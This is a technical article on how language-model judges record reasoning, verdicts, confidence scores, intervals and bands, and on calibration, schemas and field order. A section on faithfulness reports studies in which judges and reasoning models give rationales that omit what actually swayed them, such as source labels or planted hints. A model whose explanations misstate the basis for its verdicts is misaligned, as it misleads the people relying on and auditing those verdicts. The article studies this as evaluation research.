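# Reasoning, confidence scores, intervals and bands in structured evaluations of language-model responses

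## The evaluation record and its fields

An evaluation record is the structured output in which an automated grader stores its verdict on a language model's response, usually with reasoning and an indication of how likely the verdict is to be right. Developers use these records to compare models, monitor products, and decide which verdicts a person should check. Software reads the fields one at a time, so each field needs a definite meaning, but the meanings vary widely between systems.

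A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A judge model is a language model that grades or compares responses, often those of another model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a judge more narrowly, as one model together with one prompt that contains the grading criteria, because the best prompt depended heavily on the model across the 37 models and five prompt designs tested.

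### A running example

Suppose a user asks which river is the longest in Europe, and a model answers that it is the Danube. A judge model reads the question and the answer and returns this:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "The response names the Danube. The Volga is longer.",
  "verdict": "incorrect",
  "confidence": 0.90,
  "interval": [0.85, 0.95],
  "band": "high"
}
```

The record is written in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format for named fields and their values. The judge marks the response incorrect. The reasoning field gives grounds for that verdict, but the record does not guarantee that those grounds produced it.

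In this record, the confidence score of 0.90 is the probability that the *verdict* is right, which leaves only a 0.10 probability that the Danube is the correct answer. The score is easy to misread as the quality of the response, and a dashboard that showed it that way would make an answer that is probably wrong look good.

The interval gives a range around the score. To check it, a reader needs to know which quantity the range should contain and how often, and the record includes neither. The band converts the score into a word such as "high", which is informative only alongside the rule that defines it, for example that every score of 0.80 or above counts as high. If the judge writes the word instead of software deriving it from the score, the word may not match the score.

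Whether the 0.90 can be trusted depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination means that scores differ between cases with different outcomes. The forecaster discriminates if she gives higher chances of rain on days that turn out wet than on days that stay dry. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

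### What a schema can enforce

A schema describes the structure a record must have, and JSON Schema is the usual language for writing one. A developer can use it to require that `confidence` be a number, that `band` be one of three words, and that every field be present.

Asking for this shape in a prompt does not guarantee it, but constrained decoding comes much closer to doing so. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. At each step, a grammar engine, the program that keeps track of the schema, works out which tokens can validly come next, given the text so far. It masks the others by setting their probability to zero, and the model's next token comes from those that remain. This repeats until the model produces the end-of-output token.

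In the running example, after the opening quotation mark of the `band` value, the mask allows only tokens that can begin "low", "medium" or "high". At the `confidence` value, it allows a digit but not the word "fairly". Both 0.90 and 0.60 are legal numbers, so the mask does not affect the choice between them. A record about the Danube with the wrong verdict and a baseless score would also pass.

The companies that sell this feature also distinguish between valid format and correct content. In its developer documentation page *Structured outputs*, Anthropic guarantees valid JSON, the right field types and all required fields. In its page of the same name for Gemini models, Google promises syntactically correct JSON. It still tells developers to validate the values and to plan for output that fits the schema but has the wrong content.

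Even the guarantee of form has gaps, because engines support only part of JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on nearly 10,000 real schemas, and the best engine handled twice as many as the worst. The commercial engines covered the fewest schemas but complied very reliably with those they accepted. The engines have changed since those results came out in January 2025, but gaps remain, and one directly affects confidence scores. Gemini's structured outputs accept a minimum and a maximum for numbers. According to AWS, structured outputs on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, do not, and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists the same restriction for Claude. On those services a schema can require a number but can't limit it to between 0 and 1, so a judge that writes 90 where the developer expected 0.90 still passes. No version of JSON Schema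 has a keyword for comparing one value with another, so an interval running from 0.95 down to 0.85 would pass on any engine.

People disagree about whether the constraint also affects the quality of the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. *Structured Output*, a page of Inspect's documentation, warns that a schema has unknown effects on task performance and mentions early research in which models did worse. Geng and colleagues instead found gains of up to 4% on the tasks they tried. The institute advises testing the effect on the task at hand, which seems right given how small and mixed the reported effects are. It also tells developers to keep validating output even in "strict" mode, since some models do not follow the setting.

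### Whose confidence the field holds

The number in the confidence field can be the answering model's rating of its own answer, the judge's rating of its own verdict, or a score computed afterwards by software outside both models. The finished records can look identical in all three cases.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, prompts each model for an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A judge model then fills in four fields. `extracted_final_answer` holds the answer the judge found in the response, `reasoning` explains whether it matches the reference answer, and `correct` is yes or no. The judge copies the last field, `confidence`, from the response, so it records the answering model's confidence rather than the judge's. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark, uses OpenAI's o3-mini to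 extract and judge the answers.

In the running example, the verdict is "incorrect" and the confidence is 90. Under the benchmark's convention, these values mean the answering model was badly overconfident about the Danube. If the judge is rating its own verdict, the same values mean the judge has probably caught a mistake.

Under the benchmark's instructions, the judge enters a confidence score of 100 when the response doesn't contain one. If a model gives a score of 60% on 80 questions and omits it on another 20, its average recorded confidence is 68%, even though it never gave a score above 60%.

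*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) handles the same situation differently, partly on questions from the same benchmark, by using three separate model calls. A solver answers the question or abstains. A parser reads the solver's free-form text and returns JSON with three fields: `final_answer`, `confidence` and `reasoning_trace`. A judge then compares the extracted answer with the reference and returns only a verdict of correct or incorrect and a tidied version of the answer. The parser is instructed not to invent content, and a missing confidence becomes `null` instead of 100. With the nulls left out, the model in the example above would average 60%. If the solver expresses its confidence in words, a table fixed before the experiment converts them to a number. The score still comes from the answering model, but its value also depends on whoever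 wrote the table.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, documents a format in which the judge rates its own confidence. In Datadog's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators*, an example schema for compliance checks has a true-or-false field `is_compliant`, a `confidence_score`, an `issue_count` and a `reasoning` field. The schema describes the score as "Confidence level of the evaluation from 0 to 1". This range appears only in the description, as guidance for the judge, so the schema would accept any number.

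dottxt's *Chain of Thought*, a guide from a company that makes software for structured output, has a stricter schema for sorting support tickets. A model returns a category, one to three short pieces of evidence, a summary of the decision, and a confidence that the schema does hold between 0 and 1. In the sample record the model files a crash on Android 15 under "technical" with a confidence of 0.91. dottxt suggests approving high-confidence decisions automatically and sending the rest to a person. That is a sensible use for a score that discriminates well, but dottxt offers no figures on how often decisions at 0.91 turn out to be right.

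In the third arrangement, a program produces the score instead of a model. It might run the Danube judge ten times, count nine verdicts of "incorrect" and store 0.90, which is agreement confidence. Or it might store the probability that the judge assigned to the token "incorrect", which is token confidence. Software can produce the label too. Datadog lets customers attach a short function that runs after the judge finishes. Its sample function checks whether each of four criteria has a score of at least 0.7 and an acceptable category. It then picks a label based on the number of failures, from `high_quality_response` for none to `low_quality_response` for three or more. Anyone with the judge's output can recompute that label exactly, unlike a label the judge writes itself.

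Many records have no confidence field. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier* reproduces the prompts that Bedrock uses when that model acts as judge. The JSON versions ask for `reasoning` and then `answer`, an order that may affect the verdict, and AWS converts the answer to points. On the correctness test, "correct" earns 2, "partially correct" 1 and "incorrect" 0. These points measure only the response, so a clear-cut 0 and a doubtful 0 look the same. In Inspect, the sample scorer's record has a value, an answer and an explanation, so developers have to decide where to store confidence. UK AISI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which documents Inspect's version of the benchmark, records a December 2025 fix to where confidence was stored. It had been in a metadata field that Inspect does not combine across repeated runs, so the institute moved it next to the verdict to correct the calibration figure.

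The formats above follow no visible common standard. JSON Schema standardizes how a developer declares a field, but not what a field named `confidence` means. The formats differ in the field's name, its scale (0 to 1 or 0 to 100), how a missing value is handled, and which model's judgment the value reflects. None includes an interval. Anyone who receives such a record from another team needs the prompt and the code that produced it, because the field names alone do not specify these details.

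### When the format fails

When nothing enforces the requested format, models fail to follow it at very different rates. Biskupski and Kleber asked 37 models for a JSON object with two fields, an explanation followed by a verdict, on 15 harmless test items. They raised the randomness of the output to expose unstable formatting. Only a few models consistently returned clean JSON. Most surrounded the object with other text, which a parser can handle, so the researchers kept the 30 models that included a valid object in at least 90% of their responses. Of the seven they dropped, six had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, which is very small by current standards. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names, and the researchers adapted their parser to keep it in the study.

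Newer models do better on a harder version of the task. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and asked for a matching JSON answer. Across 5,000 items, the median model met the schema 97.5% of the time. Six models never produced broken JSON, while the worst, GPT-OSS 20B, produced it on 13.2% of items. On long meeting transcripts, GPT-OSS 20B met the schema just over half the time.

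The researchers also used the transcripts for a small test of enforcement, passing the schema to the provider as well as putting it in the prompt. Compliance rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4, a difference of about seven of the 115 transcripts. All three models still fell well short of guaranteed compliance. One possible cause of the remaining failures is the study's cap of 2,048 tokens per response, since a token mask cannot complete a record that the limit has cut off.

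The contents were much less reliable than the form. The best model got 83.0% of the values exactly right on the text items. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the strict scoring counts "United States" as an error where the reference has "American". Other errors are clear, as when a model returned "25 to 35" in valid JSON for a meeting whose participants had discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35. The researchers' company makes one of the ranked models, which came sixth overall. The tasks involve extracting facts, not grading answers, but a judge filling in a record faces the same schemas and can make the same kind of mistake.

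A team also has to decide how to handle a broken record. Singh and colleagues give it zero for content. Inspect's sample scorer marks the answer incorrect and stores the parsing error as the explanation. Marking the answer incorrect is defensible when the model under test wrote the broken JSON. If a judge wrote it, the same rule would count the judge's formatting mistake as a wrong answer by the model being graded.

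## The reasoning field

The phrase "reasoning trace" can refer to a model's working, a summary of that working, or the rationale a judge writes in the record's reasoning field as part of its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in text before it answers, sometimes for thousands of tokens. Providers often keep this working private and return only a summary, which may leave out steps.

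Readers cannot tell from a field's name which of these it contains. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' records, `reasoning_trace` comes from the solver's visible response, so it omits any private reasoning before that response.

### Why field order matters

Because a model generates a record token by token, each field depends on the prompt and on the fields before it, and the model cannot go back to one it has finished. Here is the Danube record with the reasoning first, leaving out the interval and the band:

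```json
{
  "reasoning": "The response names the Danube. The Volga is longer.",
  "verdict": "incorrect",
  "confidence": 0.90
}
```

And here it is with the reasoning last:

```json
{
  "verdict": "incorrect",
  "confidence": 0.90,
  "reasoning": "The response names the Danube. The Volga is longer."
}
```

When the reasoning comes first, the judge writes "The Volga is longer" before giving its verdict, and that sentence makes "incorrect" a more likely verdict. The confidence score can then reflect both the reasoning and the verdict. When the reasoning comes last, the judge picks "incorrect" from the question and answer alone, and the reasoning can justify the verdict and score but can't change them. If the judge found a reason for doubt while writing its explanation, the recorded confidence would still be 0.90.

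Zhang, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *SEAR*, a system that grades live model traffic, write the reasoning-first order as a product of probabilities. With x for the input, r for the reasoning, v for the verdict and c for the confidence score, the Danube record becomes:

P(r, v, c | x) = P(r | x) × P(v | x, r) × P(c | x, r, v)

Each factor is the probability of one field given everything before it. When the reasoning r comes last, the factor for the verdict v is P(v | x), which no longer depends on r.

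That influence can also do harm. If the judge had begun by writing that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, which is true but irrelevant, the verdict "correct" would have become more likely.

Dottxt's *Chain of Thought* guide says that reasoning improves accuracy, but its support-ticket schema puts the fields in the wrong order: label, evidence, confidence score. The evidence can therefore inform the confidence score but not the label.

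Developers also don't always get the order they ask for. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every response to a word puzzle in JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON. Google's Gemini API used to sort fields alphabetically by default, according to documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*. In another thread, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer reports that Gemini filled in `reasoning` after `primary_categories`, and that renaming `reasoning` to `explanation` moved it to the front. In alphabetical order, the Danube judge would write the band, confidence score and interval before its reasoning, and the verdict last.

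Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, from November 2025, announced that the API now keeps the schema's field order for Gemini 2.5 and later models. According to OpenAI's documentation, its API also keeps the schema's order. A stored record may show a different order from the one the model used, because JSON treats the fields of an object as unordered, but the raw output shows the original order.

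Field order matters less for reasoning models because they reason before writing any of the record, so even a verdict in the first field depends on that reasoning. *SEAR* uses a reasoning model as its judge, which fills in about a hundred fields per conversation. The judge first writes a temporary reasoning field, which is meant only to improve the other fields and is deleted before the record is stored. Zhang, Zheng and Xu compared the results with engineers' labels on 300 conversations. With reasoning effort set low, which limits how much the model reasons, GPT-5-mini got 10.4% of values wrong without the field and 9.9% with it. At high effort, the figures were 9.3% and 9.2%. Raising the effort reduced errors about twice as much as adding the field did. The field had a larger effect on consistency. At low effort, adding it reduced the number of records with contradictory values from 34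 to 9.

### Whether reasoning first makes a judge more accurate

The early view was that a reasoning field improves a judge model's verdicts. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of research on such models, states that explanations make verdicts more accurate and bring them closer to people's. Later experiments have given mixed results, which depend on the judge, the task and how software reads the score.

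When a judge model is asked for a score from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each number. Most systems keep only the most probable number, but a system can instead average all nine, weighted by probability. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges with and without a brief explanation before the score. With averaged scores, the judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known preferred response, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 72.7% with the explanation and 79.3% without it. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, at 87.4% with the explanation and 88.0% without it.

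The main exception came when smaller judges had to name the better of two responses instead of scoring them. Without reasoning, the judge Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, another set of human preferences.

Reasoning also narrowed the spread of the scores. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses one at a time, the average standard deviation of its probabilities was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Wang, Zhang and Choi think the judge's initial uncertainty disappears once it follows a single line of reasoning.

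This affects what token confidence means. Suppose the Danube judge reasons its way to "incorrect" in 70% of runs and to "correct" in 30%, and always assigns a probability of 0.99 to the verdict it reaches. Every record would then show a token confidence of 0.99, while agreement confidence would reflect the 70/30 split.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, found the same effect but viewed it more favorably. When judges wrote their reasoning before the rating instead of after it, token confidence rose in every experiment, and judges comparing two responses declared fewer ties. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning removes ambiguity. But higher confidence does not guarantee accuracy. On their 220-item test about the 2024 Olympics, GPT-4o reasoned first and had an average token confidence of 0.968, but its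 F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was only 0.678.

The evidence for asking judges to explain their verdicts is stronger when the measure is consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checks, among other things, whether the response with the higher individual score also wins a direct comparison. Judges generally did worse on its tests when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard items, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse without one, while stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

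The most direct test of field order is a more recent paper, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which two judges decided whether medical and scientific answers met a given criterion. The judges wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more lenient than writing the critique first, so they accepted more of the answers that met the criterion but also more of those that failed it. The researchers also used the verdicts as rewards to train other models, and the verdict-first order gave the best average result in 12 of 16 settings.

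One proposed explanation is that a weak judge writes a bad critique and then follows it. The advantage was larger for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a very small model. The other judge, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model, which may be why the order mattered less for it. The evidence is limited because the correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people, but it still undermines the common advice that reasoning should always come first. A team using a small judge should try both orders on items it has labeled itself.

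### The dispute over constrained output

Researchers also disagree about whether having to fill in a schema makes a model reason worse. Tam and colleagues started the argument in 2024 by having models answer the same problems in plain text and in structured formats. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in plain text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as plain text and sometimes better, perhaps because it restricted the model to the permitted answers.

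Some of the loss had other causes. The word puzzle on which GPT-3.5 Turbo always answered first was one of the tasks where JSON mode looked worst, so field order explains part of that result. Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, a reply that dottxt published in November 2024, found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompt and ran the puzzle again on Llama 3 8B. With the same JSON prompt in both cases, accuracy was 73% without constrained decoding and 77% with it. dottxt had a commercial interest in the result, but it published the code. A second reply, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), agreed that the original study had major flaws but argued that the study's conclusion could still be right in some cases.

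Later studies measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on math, science and logic questions. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Models tended to write less when they had to use a format, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length of the response changed most. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and some of their scores rose.

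Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing a schema cannot hurt under certain conditions. Suppose the Danube judge has finished reasoning and gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.72, "correct" 0.18, and text that breaks the schema 0.10. The mask removes the 0.10 and rescales the rest, so "incorrect" rises to 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. The same happens at every token of a longer answer. If the schema allows the right answer, the mask cannot lower its probability. In tests on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same.

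The proof assumes the reasoning is already written, so it does not cover a grammar that also restricts the reasoning text. Nguyen and colleagues say such a grammar could help or hurt. That may help explain why *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in November. In its tests, requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on GPT-OSS-20B (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. But in the transcript test by Singh and colleagues, enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points on newer commercial models. The size of the loss evidently depends on the model, so results from an old 8-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to how a current model will perform.

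Researchers agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely before any format applies. In Lee and colleagues' tests, answering in plain text and converting the answer in a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. Turning on a model's private reasoning improved results in 43 but worsened them in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a single-call method in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the schema takes effect. Most of this evidence comes from models solving problems, and applying a format from the start probably does less harm when a judge is checking a simple fact.

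### Whether the reasoning explains the verdict

Even when the reasoning comes before the verdict, it may not have produced the verdict. A rationale is faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the verdict. It can be true and persuasive without being faithful. For example, a judge might correctly explain that the Volga is longer than the Danube, but have marked the answer wrong for being short.

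One way to test faithfulness is to alter the input, for example by adding a note that an expert wrote the Danube answer, and run the judge again. If the verdict changes to "correct" and the rationale discusses only rivers, the rationale has omitted the note that changed the verdict. The other way is to alter the reasoning. A researcher could change "The Volga is longer" to "The Volga is shorter" and have the judge continue from there. If the verdict is still "incorrect", it did not depend on that sentence. A record that puts the verdict before the reasoning always fails this second test, because nothing written after the verdict can change it.

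Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, used the first method with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. They attached labels to pairs of responses, such as "expert" or "LLM" for the source and 1950 or 2025 for the date. Both judges shifted toward responses labeled as expert or recent. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their rationales and instead cited the quality of the writing or the content.

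A reasoning model's private working is not reliably faithful either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its working 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. A developer who wants to rely on a judge's rationales would have to repeat the test on that judge.

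A weaker check is whether the rationale supports the verdict. In their 2026 study of field order, Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, make this check. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict passed more often than critiques written before it. The later critiques cannot have influenced the verdict, so passing this check is not evidence of faithfulness.

### What an unfaithful rationale is good for

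A rationale can be useful even if it did not produce the verdict. A reviewer can look up a claim such as "The Volga is longer" more quickly than they can judge the answer from scratch. If the claim is false, the verdict needs rechecking.

Rationales can also expose mistakes in the evaluation itself. In *SEAR*, some judges confused their own instructions with the user's request. A judge told to return JSON would record that the user had asked for a particular output format. Zhang, Zheng and Xu could identify this error only because it was visible in the reasoning field. They found it in 22 of 300 conversations for GPT-5-mini at low effort and in none for GPT-5.2 at high effort.

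The same kind of reading can reveal errors in a rubric, the list of criteria that a judge applies. Suppose a criterion requires side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", and a response mentions only cramps. If the judge fails the response for leaving out vomiting, as shown in its rationale, it has treated examples as requirements. The judge prompt that Zhang, Li and colleagues used includes a rule for this case, under which cramps are enough. A developer who sees the same complaint in dozens of rationales can add such a rule, then rerun the judge to see whether the verdicts change.

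## What a confidence score is the probability of

A probability is always the probability of some event, such as rain tomorrow, but the field name `confidence` does not specify one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard measures of calibration require a score for each item and a judgment of whether the output was correct. Nobody can check a score of 0.90 until a team decides what "correct" means.

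### The event behind the score

In the running example, the judge's 0.90 for the verdict "incorrect" could be the probability of any of these events:

- The Danube is not the longest river in Europe.
- A human annotator would also mark the answer incorrect.
- The response fails a rubric item, such as "names the Volga".
- Most raters would prefer a different response.

The four probabilities are probably close for such a simple question, but they differ more on harder material. A response that correctly names the Volga can still fail a rubric item that requires the river's length, and raters may prefer a longer response that contains a mistake they did not notice.

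A judge whose confidence is calibrated to the truth can look overconfident when it is scored against human labels. Suppose that a judge and an annotator are each right on 90% of yes/no items and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82% of the time. If the judge always reports 0.90, its confidence matches its accuracy but is eight points higher than its rate of agreement with the labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for when the annotators' error rates are known. The correction assumes that, for any given true answer, the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotator's. That is doubtful when a fluent but false answer can fool both, and shared mistakes make the judge look better than it is.

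A rubric item narrows the event to one criterion, but someone still has to decide whether the response meets it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior by AI systems, had six annotators check whether responses contained specific violations. The judge's verdict matched an individual annotator's 86.7% of the time, and two annotators matched each other 88.9% of the time. If the judge's confidence scores are the probability that an annotator agrees with its verdict, they should average about 0.87. An average of 0.95 would then be too high, but it could be right if the scores are the probability that the verdict applies the rubric correctly.

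A low confidence score means something different when a judge is predicting which response people prefer. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested judges on pairs in which one response was verifiably correct and on pairs that people had compared by preference. A score near 0.5 on the first kind of pair means the verdict may well be wrong, but on the second kind it can be exactly right, because people may split evenly.

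A quality grade from 0 to 1 is not a probability. If a judge gives an essay 0.7 for clarity, there is no event that should happen 70% of the time. A team can compare such grades with people's grades, but it can't test them for calibration. Adding a threshold creates an event, such as "most raters would give this essay at least 0.7", and the judge could then state the probability of that event.

Grades are also uncertain, and a grade does not show how uncertain it is. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same judge, changing only the random sampling. At least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most common rating for that response.

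### Negative verdicts and chance levels

If a judge can choose only "correct" or "incorrect", a team that wants to rank responses by their probability of being correct should store 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 for the Danube record. That conversion fails if the judge can also choose "partially correct", because the remaining 0.10 is then shared between "correct" and "partially correct", and the record does not show how to divide it.

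A two-way verdict with a confidence below 0.5 contradicts itself. A judge that gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.30 has given "correct" 0.70, and should have chosen "correct". If records like this are common, the judge has probably been using the confidence score to rate something else, such as the quality of the response.

The number of options also determines what a guess is worth. A score of 0.5 on a yes/no item and a score of 0.25 on a four-way item both describe pure guessing, while 0.5 on a four-way item is twice the chance level. With K options, a team can measure the distance from guessing with this formula:

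(p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

It gives 0 for both guesses and 0.33 for a score of 0.5 on the four-way item. The result measures how far the judge's confidence exceeds chance, but it is no longer a probability and should not be tested for calibration. The original score is a better guide to which verdicts a person should check, because if the scores are calibrated, verdicts at 0.5 are wrong half the time, however many options there were. A guess at an open-ended question is almost never right, so even 0.05 can be a sensible score for an answer.

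### Items on which experts disagree

People often disagree on subjective criteria. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed ratings of commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. Six people had rated each of 400 messages from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of messages for describing the change, and to 21% for explaining the reason for it. On nearly half the messages, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Studies of judge models usually treat the median or mean of such ratings as the correct answer, a practice that He, Shan and colleagues call the "ground-truth illusion".

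Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority label makes little sense on items where people disagree. If 60 out of 100 experts say the response meets a criterion on each of many items, a judge that reports 0.60 exactly matches the share of experts who say yes. But the majority label is "yes" every time, so that judge looks underconfident by 40 percentage points, and a judge that always reports 1.00 looks perfect. Each score is the correct probability of a different event. The probability that a randomly chosen expert says yes is 0.60, and the probability that the majority says yes is 1.00.

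A judge can also be unsure how the experts would split. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates this uncertainty, which more expert labels can reduce, from real disagreement among the experts, which would remain. Lail has the judge predict the whole split and measures the error by adding up the differences from the true split. If the true split is 60/40, a prediction of 90/10 has an error of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

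A single stated score did not track this error. Lail asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions, and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. When the model had no information about a die, its confidence averaged 90.9. When the description gave only a weak hint, average confidence fell to 0.4, though the error was almost the same (0.53 and 0.54). When the description allowed nearly perfect predictions, average confidence was 14.8.

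Sometimes one person finds more than one rating reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking raters to pick a single option hides this. Suppose ten people rate whether a comment is toxic. Four think only "yes" is reasonable, three think only "no" is, and three would accept either. If everyone has to pick one, the share for "yes" can range from 40% to 70%, depending on how the last three choose. If raters can mark every reasonable option, 70% accept "yes" and 60% accept "no". These shares add up to more than 100% because accepting "yes" and accepting "no" are separate events, and the same person can do both.

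The choice can affect which judge a team uses. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. A team can avoid much of this confusion by stating the event in the field's description, for example "probability that at least two of three clinicians would mark this item as met".

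### Four ways to obtain the number

After naming the event, an evaluator still has to choose how to obtain its probability. Evaluation records use four main kinds of score, which differ in cost and in the access to the model they require.

| Score | Formula | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes, divided by the top of a scale that starts at 0 | A few tokens | Text output |
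| Token confidence | For a one-token verdict, its probability; for T tokens, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T) | Almost none if read during the same run | Token probabilities |
| Agreement confidence | k/n, where k of n runs give the same verdict | n − 1 more runs | Text output with random sampling |
| Trained probe | w·h + b, where h is the model's internal state | Labeled examples and one round of training | Internal activations |

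The token formula takes a geometric mean so that long answers do not get low scores merely for being long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. The product is the probability that the model writes exactly those two tokens. The geometric mean is useful for comparing answers but is not the probability of any event.

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) object to treating even the product as the probability that something is true. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model predicting the next toss does best by always answering "heads", so training for correct answers pushes the probability of that word toward 1, while the probability of the coin landing heads stays at 0.60. Similarly, a judge with 60% of the evidence in favor of "incorrect" does best by always writing "incorrect", so its token confidence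 and its agreement confidence would both approach 1.

Another problem is that the probability of a single answer is split between different wordings, such as "Volga" and "the Volga River". Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless someone trains a separate estimator, the sound method is to have the model state the probability. Their argument concerns what the number refers to and does not show that stated confidence is accurate.

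Agreement confidence estimates how often the judge would repeat its verdict. A judge that consistently treats the Danube as the longest river would give the same wrong verdict in all ten runs. Agreement works as a probability of being correct only if each option's share of the verdicts matches how often that option is right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), which studies votes by people, gives an example with four options and vote shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Across all questions with those shares, the options must be correct 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. The number of runs also limits precision, since ten runs can only produce multiples of 0.1. Radharapu and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 runs and got the best results with 10.

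Their own method is the trained probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it uses to produce the next token. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token and fitted a weighted sum of its numbers to predict whether the verdict was right, using the Brier score as the measure of error. The developer decides what the probe's score is the probability of by choosing the labels. The probe needed about a tenth of the computation of ten runs, but it requires access to the model's hidden states, which customers of closed models do not have. It also may not transfer to new material. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probe's scores were too low, and stated confidence was better calibrated for all six main judges.

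### The same answer in different contexts

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether stated or token confidence is better. One reason may be that token confidence depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured this effect in 20 settings, using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

The researchers first asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. An automatic rule marked the guess right or wrong. Keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the mark fixed, they then fed the answer back to the model after different texts and read the probabilities of the answer's tokens each time. In one context, the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:". In another, it followed the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability.

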